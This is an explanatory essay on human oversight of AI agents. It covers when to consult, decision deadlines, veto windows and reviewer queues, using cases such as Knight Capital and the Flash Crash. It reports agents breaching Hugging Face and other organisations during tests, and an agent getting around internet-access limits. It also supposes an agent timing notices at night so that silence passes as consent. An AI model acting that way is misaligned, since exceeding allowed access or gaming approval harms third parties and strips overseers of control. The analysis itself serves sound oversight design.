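External deadlines can help when the adviser prefers to act early. Suppose the launch needs a slot in a shop window, and headquarters must take the slot when the product manager recommends it or lose it for good. Headquarters can't postpone, so it accepts as long as launching a week early is better than not launching at all. The manager can then recommend his preferred date honestly, and the typical error falls from 10.7 days to 7.0. But an agent that prefers to act early has a reason to claim that an offer expires today when it doesn't,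 so the owner should confirm the deadline with the supplier or set it herself.

In an earlier version of the paper, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015) found that an adviser who prefers to act early reveals less when the payoff is more volatile or grows faster. Volatility and growth both make the option to wait more valuable to the principal, which widens the disagreement between principal and adviser.

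### How many rounds to allow

The best number of rounds of conversation with an AI agent is zero if the agent already has all the relevant information, can't prove what it says, and has a known bias of less than a quarter of the range of possible decisions. Otherwise, the person setting up the agent can apply the rule for a single consultation to each round in turn, comparing how much the next exchange would reduce mistakes with the attention it would take and the delay it would cause.

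For example, suppose an unbiased agent knows everything about a deposit except how much the owner wants to please the supplier. Depending on that, the right figure could be anywhere within a £400 range. If the agent pays the middle of the range, its errors cost £5.33 on average. A yes-or-no question halves the range, which cuts that cost by three-quarters. Each answer takes 20p worth of the owner's attention, or 40p if she has to choose between four options. She replies after ten minutes, and each minute of delay costs 10p.

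| What the agent asks | Cost of remaining errors | Attention and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £5.33 | none | £5.33 |
| One yes-or-no question | £1.33 | £1.20 | £2.53 |
| Two yes-or-no questions in turn | £0.33 | £2.40 | £2.73 |
| One question with four options | £0.33 | £1.40 | £1.73 |

The second yes-or-no question saves £1.00 and costs £1.20, so the agent should stop after the first. If the owner replied within a minute, the second question would cost only 30p and the agent should ask it. Most of the £1.20 is the cost of delay, so the agent would do best to put both questions in one message. It can't do that if the second question depends on the first answer in ways it can't list in advance. In that case, it should compare the cost of the whole exchange with the value of the final answer, because an opening question that changes nothing by itself can still be worth asking.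 Combining the rounds also wouldn't work for Krishna and Morgan's conversation, which depends on the agent not knowing whether it will get to say more.

The question with four options saves £5.00 in errors and takes 40p of attention, so it is worth asking only if she replies within 46 minutes. If she might not reply at all, the agent needs a time limit, after which it pays the middle of the range. If the limit is 20 minutes and any reply takes ten minutes, the question is worth asking if the chance of a reply is above about 36%.

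## Decisions needed faster than a person can respond

The delays so far have done a little more harm each minute, and the owner could always decide that an answer was worth the wait. Other decisions have a hard deadline, and it doesn't help for the AI agent to ask the owner if her answer takes effect after it. Decision latency is the time from the moment a decision is needed to the moment it takes effect. Its five parts are the time taken to detect the problem, to alert a person, and for that person to understand it, decide and act.

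Suppose a thief gets into the shop's bank account and takes £200 a minute. The agent detects the theft after two minutes and messages the owner, who sees the message ten minutes later. She needs five minutes to check that the payments aren't hers, one minute to decide and four to get through to the bank. By then 22 minutes have passed and the thief has taken £4,400. Instant detection would save only £400, while an alarm that reached her in one minute would save £1,800. If the agent could freeze the account without waiting for her, the loss would be £400.

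If the account held only £1,000, the thief would empty it in five minutes. No alarm would be quick enough, because detecting the theft and phoning the bank together take six minutes. The shop would have to shorten those two steps, slow the thief down with a limit on withdrawals, or let the agent act first.

Some markets move too fast for people to respond, however much the human steps are improved. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, noted in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that trading now takes place in microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. Missile defence allows a few minutes. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and three to four for another.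 Defenders have less time than that because they must first detect the missile.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Having more time doesn't guarantee that people can use it. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty server began sending out orders without counting the ones it had already filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes failures at almost every step:

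- **Detecting and alerting.** From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- **Understanding.** Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits.
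- **Deciding.** Nobody had told the technical staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.
- **Acting.** The staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

Knight could have disconnected first and investigated afterwards. If disconnecting had cost it $100,000 a minute in lost business, doing so would have been the better choice whenever the chance of a real fault was above about 1%. A computer could have applied such a rule. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to the system that sent the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace they would have passed the limit in the first second.

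### What silence should mean

When a person can't answer in time, someone has to decide beforehand what the agent will do. Under standing authority, it acts at once, following rules a person set earlier. Under a veto window, it announces what it plans to do and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. Under a safe default, it does nothing unless the person approves in time.

Suppose the shop's agent finds an offer at noon that would save £50 and ends at 5 p.m. Ordering the wrong thing would cost £450. The owner is busy with customers, and there is a 40% chance that she reads a message before 5. Reading it takes £5 worth of her attention, and she then stops 60% of wrong orders and no right ones. Holding the order until 5 does no harm. The shop's average gain is:

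| Chance that the order is wrong | Standing authority | Veto window | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £45.00 | £44.08 | £17.08 |
| 5% | £25.00 | £28.40 | £13.40 |
| 15% | −£25.00 | −£10.80 | £4.20 |
| 25% | −£75.00 | −£50.00 | −£5.00 |

The veto window and the safe default differ only when she doesn't answer. In that case, the agent should buy if the chance of a mistake is below 50 ÷ (50 + 450), or 10%. How often she answers and how many errors she catches don't affect that cutoff, because they have the same effect under both arrangements. If the chance of a mistake is below about 2%, the veto window saves less than her attention is worth, so the agent should buy at once. If it is above about 20%, the agent should skip the order without asking, because the orders she approved would gain less than her time is worth.

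Waiting until 5 may also do harm. With a 5% chance of a mistake, the veto window is £3.40 better than buying at once, but buying at once is better if the offer has more than about an 11% chance of selling out in the meantime.

A veto window works best for actions that can wait a little and are usually right. However, silence may only mean that nobody saw the message. Knight's emails went unread for an hour and a half, which would have counted as approval under a rule that took silence as consent. An agent whose training rewarded it for getting things done might also learn to send its notices at night. The owner can guard against both problems by counting silence as consent only once she has opened the message.

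### Standing authority and the Patriot missiles

When waiting would do most of the damage, giving a system standing authority to act is the least bad choice, as long as conditions match those its rules were written for. The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, operated both in conditions that matched its rules and in conditions that didn't during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), describes it as one of the first US systems able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

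In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. But batteries also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members, and in a third the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and its operators had been trained to trust the software. The board thought a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

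With so many friendly flights, even a low error rate matters. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have flagged four friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, so nearly a third of its targets would have been friendly.

One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar display showed the Tornado as a radar-homing missile coming straight at them. The aircraft didn't answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because of a power failure its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

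People made this decision, but they had little information with which to question the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, and they hadn't received one of the sets of codes for identifying friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing that said twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to keep track of other aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment. The British inquiry also blamed the system's broad criteria for recognising missiles, the rules for firing, and training that encouraged crews to engage early. It thought that if the crew had waited, the system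 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The rules could have required different degrees of certainty for different threats. The MIT slides suggest that failing to stop a ballistic missile might cause thousands of deaths, and shooting down a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. If the first mistake would kill 1,000 people and the second ten, firing is the better choice whenever the chance that the target is a missile is above about 1%. A missile aimed at the battery's own radar endangers far fewer people. If it would kill ten, the crew should fire only when the chance is above 50%.

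The Defense Science Board recommended more control for operators. In the Tornado case, this alone would probably have changed little, because the crew already had the final say. The board also called for better displays, training and links between air defence systems. These would have given the crew a reason to doubt what the software showed.

### How trading halts buy time

A safe default is the least bad choice when stopping does little harm or a wrong action is hard to undo. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. One automatic stop helped, but many others probably made things worse.

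The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which the CFTC and SEC published that September. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell by 1.7%. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, testified that the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by 573 points in five minutes.

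At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by the exchange's owner, CME Group, explains that the safeguard takes effect when stop orders, which automatically sell once the price falls to a set level, would push the price outside a fixed range of six points, or about 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The regulators found that the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared, and when trading resumed the price stabilised.

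The five-second halt was hardly long enough for a person to take in a market crash, so much of the new buying probably came from computers or from people already watching for a chance to buy. The halt stopped each sale from setting off the next while buy orders accumulated, before anyone had worked out the cause. Longer halts do give people time to think, but the rules at the time required one only after a 10% fall, and the Dow fell about 9%. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far.

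In the stock market, many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, meant to give staff time to assess whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges might later cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The pauses protected individual firms but removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving, whereas a halt by an exchange stops buying and selling at the same time.

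A halt also has to cover every route an action can take. CME Group reports that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but that orders moved to other venues, where the price fell to one cent within two minutes. CME Group had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges, though the regulators also reported trades at one cent.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Because the trades could be undone, they had more time to decide in a meeting what nobody could have decided in the seconds when the trades took place. An AI agent's owner can also gain time by choosing payment methods that let her cancel for a day or two.

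### AI agents in 2026

AI agents now produce more activity than people can follow. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At ten seconds for each message or file, one person would need more than 190 hours to read them.

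The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Taking an hour at that point to decide what to do would have added less than half a per cent to the total. The agents worked fast, but the delay came from noticing what they had done and working out whose they were.

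In a separate case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported. The breaches went unnoticed for at most three to four months, since the company may have noticed them well before it disclosed them.

Software has to do much of the detection because nobody can read everything that such agents write. It is also reasonable to let software stop a test before anyone has reviewed the evidence, because pausing a test harms few people. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported that after an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI could apply this safe default so widely because it controlled the schedule.

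Existing law may not help much with detection. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the human-oversight rules in the EU's AI Act are poorly suited to systems designed to run largely without people. They also find that intermittent monitoring doesn't give regulators the tools to oversee agents effectively and intervene when necessary.

### Who sets the deadline

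People who argue that speed forces them to give AI systems autonomy usually treat the deadline as fixed. These cases suggest that it often isn't:

| Case | Time available | What set the pace | What could have given people more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile attack | 3 to 7 minutes of flight | The enemy | Earlier warning |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A feared enemy missile, and training to fire early | Waiting for the flight path to change |
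| Flash Crash, 2010 | 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the halt | The fund's settings and other traders' computers | A slower sale or an earlier halt |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Knight's own software | A trading limit that stopped orders automatically |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 3 days of attack | OpenAI's own agents | Earlier detection |

None of these deadlines came from nature, though some do, such as when a patient's heart stops. In four of the five cases, an organisation's own choices set at least part of the pace. In the fifth, the missile attack, the enemy alone set it. These cases are well known, most of them because they went wrong, so they can't show how common each kind of deadline is.

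The mutual fund could have sold more slowly on 6 May. In a similar earlier sale, the same company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The whole sale on 6 May took 20 minutes. Officials could only speculate that the company was selling late in the day, according to a New York Times article quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). A slower sale might have fetched a worse price if the market had kept falling, and the company would have had to weigh that risk.

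When rivals act quickly, anyone who slows down alone loses. A trader who waits for a person's approval gets a worse price than one who doesn't. An exchange can solve this by halting trading for everyone, but nobody can make a hacker wait while the company he is attacking decides what to do. Defence against automated attacks is therefore probably the strongest case for autonomy on grounds of speed. Even there, only the urgent step has to happen without a person. Software can disconnect a computer within a second and leave staff an hour to decide whether to reconnect it, what to tell customers and whom to blame. If the disconnection was a mistake, the company loses an hour's use of one computer. An attacker may set off false alarms to get computers disconnected, so the company also needs a limit on how many the software may disconnect at once.

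Many agents have no deadlines too short for a person to meet. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine for a month. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and the business lost money. Someone who checked the prices once a week could have stopped most of those sales. A company's reason for letting an agent like this set prices alone would have to be that weekly checks take too much of someone's time, not that a person would be too slow.

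## Sharing one reviewer among many AI agents

One person can easily check one agent's work once a week. But if she oversees ten agents, and each sends a request whenever it finishes something, a queue soon forms, and each request she handles delays the ones behind it. The rule for valuing a consultation took the delay as given, but with many agents the delay depends on how often they ask.

In the accounts department of the US company, a five-minute review saves $12 and takes $5 worth of the reviewer's time, so at $0.50 for each minute of delay it pays only if it holds up the payment for less than 14 minutes. She can handle 12 requests an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and the length of a review also varies at random, the average number of minutes from a request's arrival to the end of its review is

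60 ÷ (12 − requests per hour).

| Requests per hour | Average time each payment is held | Gain per review | Total gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 minutes | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| 4 | 7.5 minutes | $3.25 | $13.00 |
| 4.8 | 8.3 minutes | $2.83 | $13.60 |
| 6 | 10 minutes | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| 7.7 | 14 minutes | none | none |
| 9 | 20 minutes | −$3.00 | −$27.00 |
| 11 | 60 minutes | −$23.00 | −$253.00 |

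At 11 requests an hour the reviewer can still keep up, with five minutes to spare in an average hour. But a few requests that arrive together, or one slow review, create a backlog that takes a long time to clear. These delays come from the randomness of arrivals and review times. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average hold would fall to about 33 minutes, and if the requests also arrived at even intervals, there would be no queue.

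Reviews break even at about 7.7 requests an hour, but their total value peaks at about 4.8 because each request delays the others. At six an hour, a typical review gains $7 and holds the payment for ten minutes, which costs $5, so the net gain is $2. But one more request an hour also adds ten minutes of waiting in total to the other payments, so it causes 20 minutes of delay, which costs $10, to gain $7. At 4.8 an hour, an extra request is held for about 8.4 minutes and adds about 5.6 to the others. That is 14 minutes in all, which costs $7, the same as the gain.

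An agent that applies the consultation rule to its own payment ignores the delay its request causes for other payments. If every agent does this, requests increase until the average hold reaches 14 minutes, at which point the reviews as a whole are worth nothing. The company could prevent this by charging agents for the reviewer's time plus about $2.80 per request, the cost of the extra delay to other payments at the best level of requests. At that level, the reviewer spends only 24 minutes of each hour on reviews. Sending her more payments to fill the other 36 minutes would make the company worse off.

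### What to send to a busy reviewer

Agents can do better than a fixed quota if they can see how busy the reviewer is. Suppose 12 payments come up each hour, and an agent skips the review whenever she already has two payments to review. She then reviews eight an hour and holds each for an average of 7.5 minutes. The reviews gain $26 an hour, nearly twice the $13.60 from the best fixed quota. But anyone who knows the rule could slip a bad payment through when she is busy, so the company should always send her large or unusual payments.

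The gain also depends on which payments she reviews. Suppose 20 payments come up each hour and four of them are for $5,000, where a review saves $60. Reviewing only those four gains $205 an hour. If she also reviews four of the $1,000 payments, the gain falls to $188, because the large payments have to wait behind the small ones. Once requests are in the queue, if all reviews take about as long, she should start with the payment whose delay costs most per minute, whatever its size. That may be a small payment that a supplier needs before he will ship.

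Adding a second reviewer can cut delays by much more than half. At 11 requests an hour, two reviewers sharing one queue would hold each payment for about 6.3 minutes instead of 60, and the reviews would gain about $42 an hour instead of losing $253.

### How many agents one person can supervise

In the calculation so far, requests keep arriving however long the queue is. An agent that stops work until it gets an answer sends no more requests while it waits, which keeps the queue shorter but leaves the agent idle. Robotics researchers have studied this version of the problem, and Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. A common estimate adds the time a robot can work unattended to the time one interaction takes, then divides the sum by the interaction time. If an AI agent works for 25 minutes between five-minute reviews,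 one reviewer can handle 30 ÷ 5, or six, agents.

That figure assumes the agents never need her at the same moment. If the agents' working times and her review times vary at random, six agents each wait about 12 minutes for a review that averages five minutes, and she completes 9.7 reviews an hour instead of 12. At the accounts department's costs, the reviews are worth most, nearly $21 an hour, when she supervises four agents. With six agents they are worth about $9 an hour, and with seven they cost more than they save. The fan-out is therefore better treated as an upper limit than a target.

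Better agents can work unattended for longer, but this raises the fan-out only if review time grows by a smaller proportion. An agent that works for 50 minutes and then needs a ten-minute review has the same fan-out of six. Review time may matter more than working time, because people are already giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. It found that the share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

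They also found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Nearly nine in ten never ran more than two at once in a given week, so a queue of requests was probably not yet a serious problem for them. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI and the others were its paid contractors, so the company had an interest in the result. But a count of simultaneous sessions is less open to interpretation than a claim about productivity.

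Independent evidence on what supervising several agents is like comes from much smaller groups. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. They found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden, which the researchers attributed to switching between sessions, watching progress, and working out where a session had got to after an interruption. The researchers then built a tool to help and tested it with 16 developers, who said they could comfortably supervise more sessions with it. The developers' own impressions are weak evidence of how well they supervised.

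When requests queue for one reviewer, the time she spends recalling context can greatly reduce how many she can usefully handle. If the reviewer in the accounts department needs two extra minutes per payment to remember what the agent was doing, each review takes $7 worth of her time and she can handle only 8.6 an hour. The break-even rate falls from 7.7 requests an hour to 2.6, and the best rate falls from 4.8 to 1.4. A tool that saved her those two minutes would let her usefully review more than three times as many payments.

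### Coordinating the agents' questions

Agents can also reduce the queue by finding answers for themselves. Wang and colleagues extend their single-agent model of searching and asking, described earlier, to several agents that share one manager. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait, and it can also send the manager a question. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

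As with the single agent, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose 60 of every 100 missing answers are in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding an answer that is there. Searching once for each answer finds 30. Of the 70 still missing, 30 are in the records, so a second search for each finds 15, a success rate of 21%. A third search finds seven or eight of the remaining 55, a success rate of 14%.

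For an agent that has finished all its other work, the best policy sets two thresholds, which are the number of failed searches after which it should ask and the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. For example, suppose the manager is available in half of all periods, each period of delay costs $1, answering takes $1 worth of her time, and a search costs 10 cents. Once the agent has asked, a successful search saves $1 of the manager's time and an average of two periods of delay, or $3 in total. Searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent should stop searching after five failures.

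The number of searches before asking depends on how much it costs to interrupt the manager with a notification:

| Cost of the interruption | Failed searches before the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 0 |
| $3 | 1 |
| $8 | 3 |
| $60 | 6 |

When interruptions are only slightly disruptive, the agent should ask at once and keep searching until the reply comes. When they are very disruptive, it should search longer before asking than it would after asking, because succeeding before it asks also avoids the interruption.

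An agent with other work to do can gain by asking sooner, but it may then take up more of the manager's time. Wang and colleagues compare two agents that each have a 50% chance of finding the answer with a single search, and a manager who is available half the time. The agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the manager has to answer 50% of the time. The agent with one step of other work left should ask immediately and get on with that work if she is available. It should search only if she isn't, so she has to answer 75% of the time. Asking first is more efficient overall for this agent, so counting an agent's questions is a poor way to judge how well it uses her time.

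### Why the agents cannot be ranked one by one

A natural way to share the manager is to score each waiting question by its own urgency and its chance of being answered from the records, and have her take the highest score first. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues that treats the choice of which semi-autonomous robots a person should help as a "restless bandit", a problem in which many things keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them. Under certain conditions, the operator can then give each robot a similar score, called an index, and help the ones that rank highest.

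Wang and colleagues prove that, in their model, no such score always picks the right question, and they give an example with three tasks. The manager is always available, a search reveals at once whether the answer is in the records, and searches and answers cost only a few cents.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 75% |
| B | $1.00 | 10% |
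| C | $0.50 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for a total expected cost of $6.10, compared with $6.14 if she answers B first. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, for $7.36 compared with $7.65. The best order changes because only the manager can resolve C. A's agent will probably find its own answer while she deals with B, which leaves her free for C. If she answers A first, B's search will probably fail, so C will probably have to wait for B as well. The manager therefore can't always find the best order by scoring each request without regard to the others waiting.

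Ranking works when no search can succeed and the agents have nothing else to do. The manager should then take the questions in order, starting with the one where each period of delay does the most harm, as in the accounts department. Ranking is otherwise difficult because an AI agent, unlike a robot stuck behind a closed door, may stop needing help while it waits.

Working out the best plan for all the agents together soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each task. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the exact cost of each task if it had the manager to itself, and of each pair of tasks if the two shared her. Subtracting the two separate costs from the pair's cost gives the cost of sharing. For example, suppose the manager is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until she answers, with each period of delay costing $4 for one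 and $1 for the other. The $1 task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing her costs $2. The pairwise policy adds up these sharing costs to estimate the future cost of each possible next step, then picks the cheapest.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, the pairwise policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task first, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once before asking. These are weak baselines because none of them weighs the cost of a search against the cost of a question. A better baseline is a version of the policy that does weigh them but ignores the other agents, and the pairwise policy cost only 1.1% less than that version.

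The saving grows with the number of agents. In a separate set of simulations, adding a penalty for using shared attention saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. Someone who runs three or four agents, already more than most Codex users run, therefore loses little if each agent decides when to ask, provided it decides sensibly. The case for a central system to coordinate the questions is much stronger for someone who oversees dozens.

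Wang and colleagues also tested the policies with real language-model agents that chose suppliers for a purchase. The manager was a script that always gave the right answer. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11% compared with the version that ignores the other agents, close to the 9% their model predicted. But the saving varied greatly across the ten sets of tasks, and there was none when the manager was always available and searching was expensive.

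The model also assumes that her answers are always right and that an agent never acts on a guess. Assuming she is right fits questions about her own preferences fairly well, since she is the authority on those, but it fits payment review badly, because the reviewer misses 40% of the wrong payments and may miss more when she is rushed. At six requests an hour, a fall in her catch rate from 60% to 50% would reduce the value of all her reviews from $12 an hour to nothing, without changing the length of the queue. The policy also needs an estimate of how often she is available. When the estimate was too low by 20 percentage points, the simpler version did slightly better than the pairwise policy, whose worst result was 10% above the lowest possible cost.

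Companies already adjust how often their agents ask for human input. Wang and colleagues cite a customer story from the software company Salesforce in which the restaurant-booking service OpenTable can, when staffing is tight, change the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents pass a case to a person. They also cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to sort competing requests from their agents.

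### What happens when output outgrows review

Software companies offer the best evidence of how a large volume of AI output affects reviewers, because they record who checked what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

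In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their earlier level. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, at about 1.46 times, because output was also rising for other reasons. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

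In a queue, doubling the load can do much more than double the delay. If reviewers had been busy 40% of the time they set aside for reviews, a doubling would have tripled the average hold. The company avoided most of that by sending less work through people:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
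| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Multiplying these shares by the rise in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra work got a quick approval or no human review.

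Delays still grew. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time doesn't seem to come from fixing faults. He and colleagues attribute it to limited review capacity. However, the company applied the label itself, and the labelled changes may have been harder in ways their size doesn't capture.

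Quality did not obviously fall when there were fewer human reviews. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The consultation rule would predict this if the reviews that disappeared were mostly of routine changes. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain, so the harm may not have shown up yet. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and track which code nobody looks at.

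Review is only one of the steps at which people limit what AI can produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. With every generation of tools up to agents that work unsupervised, developers' output changed as follows:

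| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases leaves out any effect of the unsupervised agents. The researchers didn't estimate one because those agents can't release software directly, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* But the gains from earlier tools also shrank between writing code and releasing it. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

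Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that more AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important and human effort stays the same. Doubling the AI output would then raise the stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Once AI output is abundant, a faster agent adds almost nothing, but letting software do the human part of the work could add a great deal.

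Their data don't show how much of the loss happens in review and how much in testing, planning or deciding what to build. It is also unclear whether removing the human steps would be worthwhile. After mid-2025, the number of new apps grew on three of four large app marketplaces and changed little on the fourth, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase on any of them. A larger share of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. A company that lets agents approve their own work so that it can release more should therefore ask what an additional release is worth. Holding software up for a reviewer does little harm if hardly anyone is waiting for it.

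## Testing whether human approval is a real check

At the software company that wanted its engineers to double their output, reviewers began approving about twice as many changes without writing a comment. Nobody can tell from the company's figures whether a reviewer read any one of those changes carefully or only glanced at it.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent investigate several possible projects, some of them bad enough that picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. If the principal learns what the projects are worth to her, she chooses her favourite. If only the agent learns enough to choose, it proposes its own favourite, and she approves because the proposal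 benefits her on average and she knows of nothing better. In that case she still has formal authority, but the agent has real authority.

Suppose she learns about the projects with probability p and the agent with probability q. Her favourite is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

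pB + (1 − p)qαB − the cost of her effort.

If b is what the agent's favourite is worth to the agent, and β is the share of b that it gets on average from her favourite, the agent's expected payoff is

pβb + (1 − p)qb − the cost of its effort.

Each of them makes an effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it gains:

(1 − αq)B = the marginal cost of her effort,

(1 − p)b = the marginal cost of the agent's effort.

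A principal looks less closely when her agent is well informed and shares her interests, and the agent looks less hard when she is likely to overrule it.

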